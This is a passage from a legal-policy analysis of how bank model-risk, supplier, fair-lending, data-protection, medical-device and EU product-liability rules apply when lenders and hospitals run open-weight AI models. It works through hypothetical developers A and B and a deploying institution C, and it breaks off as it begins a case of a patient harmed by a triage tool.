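The passage on vendors fits open weights well because it covers "vendor and other third-party products", including "parameter values, or complete models", and weights are parameter values. A bank should understand such a model's design and development data, keep checking its accuracy, and justify any customisation it makes. C could do this for its own prompts and cut-off scores but not for B's fine-tuning, because it doesn't know what B did.

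The agencies also advise banks to look at the combined risk of models that share data or methods. If C's tools for scoring, fraud detection and debt collection all run on A's weights, a single fault in the base model could affect all three.

### Does the guidance cover a language model?

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. A footnote calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. The same footnote applies the guidance to other kinds of AI. Whether it covers C's model may therefore depend on how C gets a score out of it:

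- C could replace the model's last layer so that it outputs a probability of default instead of words. The model then generates nothing, so the guidance probably covers it.
- C could ask the model to read an application and write a score from 0 to 100. This is generative AI, so the guidance probably doesn't cover it.
- C could use the model to extract income and debts from bank statements, then put those figures into an ordinary statistical scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but probably not the language model. Even so, C can't properly validate the scorecard without checking the figures that go into it.

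All three versions could use the same weights and reject the same borrower. The second version is probably the hardest to validate, and the guidance is least useful to C there.

The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published in July by the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described this request as planned. Meanwhile, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers have had to work out many of the answers themselves.

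On 4 November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework that its examiners may use to assess banks' use of "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for artificial intelligence, which includes ordinary language models. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI and lists credit decisions among its uses. How closely a bank controls a system could depend on how much damage a failure would do, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple tool that rejects borrowers might therefore need stricter controls than an advanced one that drafts internal memos.

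According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements and doesn't change banks' existing legal obligations. Examiners could ask C where its model came from and which executive is accountable for it. Poor answers would not in themselves break a rule, but they could count against C if the model later caused illegal refusals.

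*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations in September. The federal guidance is for banks, so it doesn't cover an online lender without a bank charter.

Some supervisors outside the United States take a different approach. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own model risk principles to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it could cover one that writes assessments of borrowers. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk under which financial institutions should have controls for third-party risk, fairness, explainability, human oversight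 and testing. This approach suits open weights better than the American one, because C would have the same duties whichever way it got the score.

### Supplier rules without a supplier

Banks also have to manage their relationships with the companies they depend on. The main US text is the federal banking agencies' June 2023 guidance on third-party relationships. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) summarises it as a life cycle of planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. A downloaded model seems at first to fall outside the guidance, because C has negotiated no contract and A provides no service.

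The definition is broader, however, and covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise", which Oversight Institute's *OCC Bulletin 2013-29* traces to the OCC's 2013 guidance. The 2023 text adds that a relationship may exist without a contract or payment. An examiner could argue that a bank that relies on A's model for every loan has such a relationship with A. But the parties to an arrangement normally know about each other, and A doesn't know about C.

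Whether the third-party guidance applies matters less than it seems, because even if it did, C could only investigate A before downloading the model and delete the file afterwards. C could not negotiate, and it would have no service to monitor. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, gives a simpler rule that puts models a bank builds or tunes under model risk management and models it rents under the third-party guidance. B's version doesn't fit neatly into either group, because C neither tuned it nor rents it.

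The EU definition is narrower. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates how banks, insurers and many other financial firms manage their technology. Its rules on suppliers cover digital and data services provided "on an ongoing basis". A published a file once, so A is very unlikely to be a supplier under DORA. If it were one, C would have to enter it in a register and sign a contract with the terms DORA prescribes. For important functions, which would probably include credit scoring at a bank, these terms include audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier.

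Under DORA, C still has to keep an inventory of the technology it runs itself, manage the risks and test the software. The Act lists open-source analysis as one possible test. A supplementary Commission regulation also requires firms to test proprietary software before they use it and, where feasible, source code from suppliers or open-source projects. These tests mostly look for security weaknesses. They might find malicious code packaged with the weights, but they would not find that the model scores self-employed borrowers too low.

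If C rents computers from a cloud company, the supplier rules apply again, but only to the part that the cloud company supplies.

| How C runs the model | US third-party guidance | DORA's contract rules | What no contract covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own computers | Probably doesn't apply | Don't apply | The weights and how A and B trained them |
| On rented computers | Applies to the cloud company | Apply to the cloud company | The same |
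| Through a cloud company that hosts the model and returns answers | Applies to the hosted service | Apply to the hosted service | Usually how A and B trained the model |
| Through a consultancy that tunes and maintains it | Applies to the consultancy | Apply if this is an ongoing digital service | How A trained the model |

An auditor could therefore inspect the data centre thoroughly and learn nothing about the scores. DORA also lets the European supervisory authorities directly oversee the technology suppliers on which the financial sector depends most. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. But publishing weights does not by itself bring a developer under this oversight, even if hundreds of banks use them.

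According to Quartz (2026), American examiners expect banks to show that they could leave a vendor whose system is compromised. Downloaded weights make it easier to change hosts because C can copy them to another company's servers. If the fault is in the weights, though, moving them won't help, and C may need months to replace the model, as DoorDash estimated for one of its own.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why a regulated firm may not know about risks it is supposed to manage. Its suppliers may withhold what they know, usually for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they created a risk. Some risks also appear only when several companies' technologies are combined. The researchers, whose work Microsoft funded, would still give the regulated firm primary responsibility but would make the other companies share it. They quote the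 Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that regulators may be unable "to identify a de facto responsible party" when AI acts autonomously. C is easy to identify as the responsible party for its loans because it is the lender, but it may not know enough to do what the law requires.

### Giving a rejected borrower the real reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and gives rejected applicants the right to know why. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If the lender refuses, it must either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score.

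These duties apply to creditors, roughly anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the course of business. A and B take no part in C's decisions, so C alone has to give the reasons. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, a lender that arranges for a third party to send the notice is not liable for the third party's mistakes if the lender gave it accurate information in time and had reasonable procedures. C gets no similar protection if its model cannot supply the information.

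The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. This is simple with a traditional scorecard because each factor earns points. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. In this made-up example, C would give payment history as the main reason, followed by income.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Shortfall |
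|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Income | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 20 | 5 |

A language model that reads a whole application and returns one score has no such table. As with the hiring tool, C can't rely on the reasons the model generates when prompted. It would be safer for C to change one fact at a time and rescore the application. If the applicant scored 52, needed 60, and gets 63 once C removes her missed payments, those are probably a principal reason. This is slower, and it can mislead when facts interact, for example if missed payments only affect the score when income is also low. The commentary accepts methods that produce results substantially similar to those of its own methods, but doesn't explain how to judge similarity when the model assigns no points.

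C might also discover a reason it would prefer not to disclose. The commentary requires the lender to give the actual reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, and gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. Suppose C's tests show that the model gives lower scores to people who write in imperfect English. C could not omit this and mention only income, but disclosing it would give the applicant good evidence for a claim of national origin discrimination.

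C could avoid most of these problems by extracting facts with the language model and scoring them on a transparent scorecard. The reasons would come from the scorecard, and if the model misread a bank statement, the applicant could spot the error when she saw "excessive debts" on the notice. Under the commentary's rule for combined systems, if she fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from that stage, so C could not reject her with a language model and have a loan officer write a more conventional explanation afterwards.

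Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, C must also tell the applicant if it relied on information from outside sources, such as a credit report. Under the commentary, this notice does not replace the specific reasons. The distinction matters more as lenders use new kinds of data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, and adds that a borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that Colorado's disclosure duties will apply to banks too, and PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's newly adopted rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

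### What survived the withdrawal of the CFPB's circulars

The CFPB used to give more detailed guidance on how these rules applied to AI. In a 2022 circular, it said that a lender could not excuse itself by arguing that its technology was too complicated to understand. It also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so a lender must be able to check their accuracy. In 2023, it told lenders not to pick the nearest match from its sample list of reasons. In its example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of her spending would probably have to describe the behaviour that counted against her, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

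The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In the notice, the CFPB calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and says it is reducing its enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the notice contains no criticism of the specific interpretations (NCLC, 2025). This seems right for C, because the circulars mostly applied rules that are still in ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary. A court could no longer treat the circulars as the CFPB's current view, but it could easily reach the same conclusion from the regulation.

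The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026, removing disparate impact from 21 July, but none of the main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) affects the duty to give reasons. This duty may become more useful to borrowers, since a notice can reveal a problem that they could no longer challenge under Regulation B through statistics alone. Under ECOA, borrowers can sue without waiting for the CFPB to act, and can recover their actual losses and punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case.

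### When a score is itself a decision

EU data protection law gives borrowers similar rights. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

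In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes a credit decision when one company calculates a score and another refuses the loan. After a lender refused someone credit, the German credit agency SCHUFA would not reveal what went into the person's score or how it weighed each item. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would usually not have the information to explain it.

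If C runs the model itself, it both calculates the score and refuses the loan, so this gap does not arise. A and B are not responsible under Article 22 because they never handle the applicant's data. C probably cannot avoid the article by having a loan officer sign each refusal, because the Court's reasoning suggests that the score counts as the decision if the officer nearly always follows it. If C instead buys scores from a company that runs A's weights, that company may have to answer for the score as SCHUFA did, and the borrower has a second company to ask.

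In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

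Under this ruling, C could not satisfy a borrower by sending her a link to A's weights. The weights contain the whole formula, but nobody could learn from billions of numbers why C refused the loan. The one-change-at-a-time test that C might use for its American notices would help her much more. It would also tell her more than American law requires, because the CFPB's commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against her. The Court asks how C used the borrower's own data, so C may be able to give an adequate explanation without seeing A's training text or B's examples.

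The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for consumer loans. If the credit assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her view and request human review. These rights apply even if the processing was not the sole basis for the decision, so C cannot avoid them by leaving the final decision to a loan officer. They also create work for C's staff, because a reviewer needs more than the model's score to judge whether it was wrong.

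## Who answers when a hospital runs its own open-weight model?

The rules for a hospital's own model depend mainly on what the model is intended to do. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis, monitoring or treatment. General-purpose software is not a device, even when doctors use it. American law is similar, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer the purpose from labels, advertising and other evidence.

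A developer stays outside medical device law as long as it presents its model as a general one. Even the developer of a medical model may fall outside it. Google trained its open-weight MedGemma on medical text and images, but its model card says the outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. Google leaves others to adapt and validate the model.

The manufacturer is whoever gives the model a medical purpose and supplies the result under its own name. It has to manage the risks, gather clinical evidence and report serious incidents. In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally also needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that examines devices before they receive the CE mark and go on sale.

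Suppose B fine-tunes A's weights on emergency records and describes the model in its model card as sorting patients by urgency. B has then given the model a medical purpose. Because the MDR does not separate models from systems as the AI Act does, B would find it harder to avoid duties under the MDR by uploading only weights, although it could argue that weights do nothing until someone adds code. If B instead labels the model "for research only" in the card, the duties probably move to C. MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), from a group of national device authorities, takes this view of research products in general. A hospital that gives one a medical purpose must meet the rules for devices it makes itself.

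### Doing the supplier's work

Device makers have long used software from developers who have no obligations to them. FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), first issued in 1999, covers generally available components, such as operating systems, whose life cycle the manufacturer does not fully control. Under the guidance, the manufacturer "still bears the responsibility" for the device's safety. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, has a similar category called software of unknown provenance. This category includes components not developed for medical devices, which fits A's base model, and earlier software without adequate development records, which probably fits B's version.

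Suppose a software firm sells a triage tool built on A's weights. The table combines the main steps in the two texts.

| What the manufacturer does | How well it works for a language model |
|---|---|
| Identifies the component, its maker and the exact version, and checks that the device loads the right one | Well, since a digital fingerprint of the file reveals any change to the weights |
| Specifies the hardware and software the component runs on | Well, if the list includes settings that affect the answers, such as how much the firm has compressed the weights |
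| Defines what the component must do, and its limits | Partly, because the firm can set its own requirements but A may not know the model's limits with emergency patients |
| Reviews the known defects | Badly, because the faults are mostly tendencies, and no one keeps a complete list |
| Tests the exact version inside the finished device | Partly, because small changes in wording can change an answer |
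| Works out what harm a failure could do, and protects against it | Well, because the protection can sit outside the model |
| For higher-risk devices, shows that the developer's methods were sound | Badly, unless A has published a lot about its training |
| Plans for the developer changing or abandoning the component | Well for keeping the old version, badly for getting it repaired |

Testing can partly make up for the missing information. If the firm runs the tool on 3,000 past cases and finds no dangerous mistakes, the true rate is probably below about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An emergency department with 60,000 patients a year could still have up to 60 such mistakes annually. The estimate also holds only if future patients resemble past ones and staff describe them in similar ways.

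For devices whose failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury, the FDA recommends evidence that the software developer's methods were adequate for that use. A vendor can keep its methods confidential by sending them directly to the agency in a "master file", which device makers can then rely on. The developer of an open-weight model could do this too, but it sells nothing to device makers and has little reason to.

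If the firm cannot get that evidence and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the FDA warns that the component may not be suitable. Its suitability then depends largely on the safeguards around the model. For example, the firm could send every patient with chest pain or low oxygen straight to a nurse, regardless of the model's output. This approach suits a model whose mistakes will be caught by something else, but not one that decides alone which patients can safely wait.

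### Tools that never leave the hospital

If C builds the tool for its own patients, no manufacturer has put it on the market. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts such in-house devices from most of the regulation, though they must still meet its general safety and performance requirements. According to the MDCG, making a device from another type of product counts as manufacturing, and in-house software for a hospital's own staff can qualify. A triage tool built on downloaded weights therefore fits easily, if C meets the other conditions:

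- C keeps the tool within its own legal entity, which can include several hospitals.
- It makes and uses the tool under a suitable quality management system.
- It shows that no equivalent CE-marked device on the market meets the patients' needs well enough.
- It documents the design, manufacture and performance, and publishes a declaration about the device.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.
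- It does not manufacture on an industrial scale.

The condition about equivalent devices is likely to cause C the most trouble. Saving money does not justify an in-house device, so C cannot rely on open weights being free. It would need a clinical reason, for example that the approved products are for adults and C treats children. If a suitable CE-marked product appears later, C does not have to stop at once, but it should start moving to that product.

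The hospital has to explain how it made the tool, although others made the model, its most important part. The documentation should cover software development and supplier control, but the hospital may have little more than two model cards to work from. It can disclose this gap, because its public declaration may list requirements that the device does not fully meet, with reasons. No notified body checks those reasons, although the national authority can ask for the file, and member states can restrict particular types of in-house device.

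C would lose the exemption if patients used the tool at home, or if it gave the tool to a hospital in another legal entity. Uploading its fine-tuned weights to a hub would probably count as giving them away. But under the MDCG's guidance, a written procedure for making a device is not a device, so hospitals can share the procedure. C could presumably publish its method, and a neighbouring hospital could download the same base model and follow it. Each hospital would then answer for its own tool, even though the two might be almost identical.

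American law has no close equivalent to Article 5(5). Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice do not have to register with the FDA, and the agency's policy on medical apps does not treat them as manufacturers. A doctor can share an app with colleagues in a group practice, but she becomes a manufacturer if she promotes it for general use by other doctors. This policy covers practitioners, and it is unclear how far it protects a hospital with thousands of staff.

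C could also point to a March 2025 decision by a Texas federal court, which held that tests that laboratories develop and perform themselves are services, not devices. The comparison is weak, because Congress has expressly excluded only some kinds of medical software from the definition of a device, which implies that other software can be one.

### When decision support is not a device

One of those exclusions covers some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

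- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's judgement with recommendations, without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

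The FDA became more lenient on the third condition this year. Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options still fails it, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that critics said the FDA's 2022 version added limits that Congress had not written. Because the new policy only concerns enforcement, the FDA could change it without a change in the law.

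An emergency triage tool would still fail the fourth condition, because the FDA considers staff unlikely to have time to review software's reasoning when making urgent decisions. The FDA's examples of devices include sepsis alerts and a tool that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The new leniency could apply to a tool that sorts people with chronic back pain into one recommended form of care, but not if it also handled acute back pain after an accident.

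If C chooses a less urgent task, such as suggesting follow-up appointments, it should describe in plain language how the tool works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether it suits her patients. One of the FDA's examples is a mammogram follow-up tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The tool is still a device, partly because doctors aren't told details such as the patients' ethnicity or whether the developer tested it on separate data. C knows even less about A's training text than those doctors know about the mammogram data.

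C has a better chance if the model only matches a patient's record to a published guideline and shows the relevant passage. The doctor can then check the recommendation against the guideline without knowing how A trained the model. She also needs to see which facts the model took from the record and whether anything was missing. This setup resembles the lender's use of a language model to extract facts for a transparent scorecard.

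### What the hospital and its doctors owe

Even if the FDA never regulates the tool, C has duties to its patients. A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits health-care providers that receive federal funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The rule covers most hospitals because they receive Medicare and Medicaid funding. Covered providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination.

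The rule works best for a formula, such as a kidney-function equation, because a hospital can see whether race is one of its terms. But a language model that processes a whole record will usually be given the patient's age and sex, and often her first language or a disability, so C should assume that its tool is covered. C could remove some of these details, but age and sex often matter clinically, and other facts in the record can hint at the rest. A better check is the test that a lender could use, which here means changing one detail at a time in past cases to see whether the urgency score changes without a medical reason.

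The rule binds C, the care provider, but not A or B unless they also receive federal health funding. It requires reasonable efforts, so C is not automatically in breach if it misses a bias. C could argue that it had no information from the developers, but that argument is weaker for an open-weight model because C can test it as often as it likes.

Federal transparency rules do not fill the gap. Under a 2024 rule, developers of certified health-record software have had to describe the predictive tools they supply with it, including how those tools were trained and tested for fairness. If a records vendor built A's model into its product, the vendor would have to provide these descriptions or show which ones were missing. If C runs the model on its own servers, the rule does not apply to A, B or C, since none of them supplies certified software. C can record the same details itself, but nobody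 has to supply them. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement.

The clinician remains responsible for her own decisions. In a malpractice case, courts generally compare her care with what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and following the software is not a defence in itself. If the tool ranks a patient as low priority despite signs of a heart attack that a careful nurse would have noticed, the nurse and usually her employer may be liable. Her care could also be challenged if she ignores a correct warning, though she can defend herself more easily if she gave standard care.

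The FDA describes automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, either by following bad advice or by failing to act because no alert appeared. Time pressure makes it stronger. The hospital can reduce the risk by having nurses record their own assessment before they see the model's, but if it bought the tool to save time, it may be tempted to drop this step.

### Who notices when one update upsets another system?

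A hospital rarely runs only one model. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each tested and acceptable on its own. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The fourth helps allocate beds, using the alarm system's estimate of whether a patient will deteriorate.

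The first vendor then retrains its model on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such changes in its original assessment, so the update is probably not a substantial modification under the AI Act. However, the other systems were designed to use the old scores. For example, if the ward system uses more sensitive alarms for patients with a risk score above 10%, an 80-year-old whose score drops from 12% to 8% would get less sensitive alarms. Her new score may be more accurate, but the ward vendor chose the 10% threshold using the old scores.

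Schnurr finds that the Act has few rules on who must tell whom about changes. The first vendor must monitor its own system, including, under Article 72, interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but it may not know which products receive its scores. The ward vendor has the same duty, but even if its alarms start to miss patients, it can't see that the scores have changed unless the hospital tells it. The hospital must monitor the systems as their instructions require and report risks to the vendors.

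The hospital is best placed to notice, because probably only it knows that all four systems are connected. It may also have a stronger legal duty than it expects. The MDCG counts combining devices as manufacturing if the combination creates a new device. Passing a score from one system to another may not be enough for that, but a hospital that connected four systems to manage a patient's whole operation would have reason to worry that it counts as a manufacturer.

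If C ran its own open-weight model for the first step, it could test any change by running past cases through all four systems, and keep the old weights if the alarms got worse. With a hosted product, C might have to negotiate for notice and a chance to test. But running its own model would also make C the only party that could warn the other vendors, who may never have tested their products with that model's scores.

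### The AI Act and the reform of device law

Annex I of the AI Act divides EU product laws into two groups. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the Section A laws, including medical devices. For products under the Section B laws, the requirements mostly apply only through each sector's own rules. In March 2026 the European Parliament wanted to move the Section A laws into Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, but the final deal in May moved only the machinery law. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers and had lobbied for a single set of rules, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI got an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices did not.

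The final text of the European Union's Digital Omnibus gives device makers a smaller concession by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements for products already covered by laws that provide equivalent protection. Until the Commission does so, manufacturers have to prepare for both sets of rules, although the high-risk rules for AI in devices do not start until August 2028.

The reform of device law could reopen the question. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would put medical devices in Section B. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* reports that it would also relax the classification of certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. The Act treats a device as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it, so software that moved to a class without such an assessment would normally no longer be high-risk.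 According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal, but the proposal was not yet law by early December 2026.

A tool that C builds itself probably isn't high-risk as a medical device, because Article 5(5) requires no outside assessment. But Annex III separately lists emergency patient triage, so C's triage tool is high-risk anyway, and C is its provider, with duties that begin eight months before those for devices. Annex III doesn't list in-house models that warn of deterioration on a ward, although a missed warning could be just as dangerous as a triage error. Such a model would probably have to meet only the conditions of Article 5(5).

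The Commission's power to limit AI Act requirements could also leave a gap. For example, it might drop the Act's quality management duty for medical devices because the MDR already has a detailed one. But Article 5(5) exempts hospitals from that detailed duty and requires only an "appropriate" system. If the Commission did not treat in-house devices separately, C's triage tool could face weaker rules than either law sets for a product on sale.

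## Who pays under the EU's new product liability rules?

The AI Act and device law set duties for a hospital that builds its own triage tool, but neither compensates a patient whom the tool injures. She can turn to product liability law, which makes the manufacturer of a defective product strictly liable, meaning it must pay even if it was careful. She must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

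The EU has had product liability rules since 1985, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), settles the dispute by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud.

### Where and when the rules apply

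The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU, so if A published its weights in 2025 and C builds a tool on them in 2027, the new rules apply to C's tool but probably not to A's weights. A patient could argue that every download is a new copy and therefore a new product, but no court has decided this yet.

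Each member state also has to pass its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three that had finished by about August (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany passed its act on 8 October, while Austria's draft had not reached parliament as a government bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient normally can't rely on the Directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. She may be able to rely on it against a public hospital, which EU law treats as part of the state.

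### Who counts as a manufacturer

The Directive gives the injured person several possible defendants:

- whoever develops a product, has someone else develop it, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on it;
- the maker of a defective component, if the component made the finished product defective;
- whoever substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service;
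- whoever develops a product for its own use.

Under recital 13, a provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, should count as a manufacturer. C is usually the provider of the system it assembles, so it has little room to argue that it only uses software.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. C is probably not an importer of A's weights, because an importer supplies a foreign product to the EU market and C only uses it. A representative could be a more useful defendant, but the AI Act exempts most open-source developers from appointing one.

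The hub is unlikely to be liable instead. A distributor can be liable if, within a month of being asked, it fails to name a manufacturer or other responsible party in the EU, or its own supplier. The same rule covers online shopping platforms that lead consumers to believe they are the seller. A hub that stores a file under B's user name does not give that impression, and it would argue that it is an intermediary, not a distributor.

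### Are weights software or information?

Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product and gives e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software" as examples. A could argue that weights are also information, since a weights file is a list of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it. The Directive treats one kind of file as a product, the digital design that controls a machine such as a 3D printer, and A could add that legislators would have listed weights too if they had wanted to include them.

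The better argument is that the Directive covers model weights as software. A computer uses the weights to calculate every answer, whereas people read an e-book and decide what to do with it. The Directive covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution", and a model's weights determine almost everything about what happens when the model runs. Excluding weights would also let a developer avoid liability just by putting them in a separate file from the few lines of code that run the model.

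Even if weights alone were not a product, they could still be a component, which is "any item, whether tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product. A's weights fit that description once C builds them into its tool. Recital 36 weakens A's possible objection that only the maker of a product can be a manufacturer. It requires a component to be a product in its own right only where someone adds it outside the control of the finished product's manufacturer, and C adds the weights itself.

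### Does giving weights away to win customers count as commercial?

The Directive exempts free and open-source software if whoever "developed or supplied" it was not acting commercially. This exemption covers a student who uploads a fine-tuned model as a hobby and, in principle, a non-profit. It is harder to say whether it covers a company that publishes weights for free in the hope that people who try them will later buy its hosted service.

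Company A can point to recital 14, under which uploading software to an open repository does not in itself put the software on the market. The recital's examples of commercial supply are charging a price and taking personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility, and Company A does neither.

But an activity can be commercial even if the product is free. The Directive's definitions cover supply "free of charge", and recital 26 gives the example of products that a company hands out in a sponsoring campaign. Free weights that advertise a paid service seem similar. The recital on repositories also makes an exception for uploads in the course of a commercial activity, so uploading a model to a repository does not settle whether the exclusion applies. Januschewsky, who develops software himself, would not expect the exclusion to cover a free tool on his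 own company's website, though he isn't certain. He is probably right, and B, the small firm that uploads a model to advertise its skills, would then be outside the exclusion too.

A company that sells optional support can still qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Under the Directive, however, selling that support could be evidence that the company published the weights commercially. The company could therefore have no duty to give C documentation but still have to compensate C's patient.

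Some open-weight models may not qualify for the open-source exemption even if they are supplied non-commercially. Recital 14 describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, change and distribute it. Meta's Llama licence probably does not fit this description because it limits the number of users. An injured person could also argue that a model released without its training data and code is not open source, because only the developer can rebuild it. The developer would answer that anyone can modify the weights, which is the purpose of the freedom to change software.

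The wording "developed or supplied" could also create a loophole. Suppose a company trains a model for its business and gives it to an independent foundation, which publishes it. On a literal reading, the exclusion applies because the foundation supplies the model non-commercially. A court would probably ask whether the foundation was really independent. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), repeats the phrase without defining commercial activity, so the courts would have to decide what counts.

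### An excluded model inside a product on sale

Suppose a university publishes weights non-commercially and a software firm builds them into a triage tool that it sells to hospitals. Under recital 15, the firm is liable for damage that the weights cause, but the university is not. The German bill states this explicitly in its section on components. A patient harmed by the tool can still claim her full loss from the firm, which cannot defend itself by arguing that the fault was in the university's weights.

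If A published the weights commercially, the patient could sue A as well as the firm. They would be jointly and severally liable, so she could claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. Neither could use a contract or a licence to limit what it owes her, so the disclaimer in A's licence would not affect her claim.

The disclaimer may still matter between the companies. The Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small software maker whose component it uses. A permissive licence is not a negotiated agreement, but C accepts its terms by using the model, and a court could decide that a general disclaimer includes such a waiver. According to Covington's tracker (2025, updated August 2026), the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and the German government explained that ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

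### A patient sues hospital C

In 2027 a woman arrives at C's emergency department with nausea and jaw pain. C's triage tool, which C built from B's fine-tuned version of A's model, gives her a low urgency score. She is having a heart attack that a doctor could have treated at once, but she waits four hours and is left with permanent heart damage. Her medical costs and lost earnings come to €200,000.

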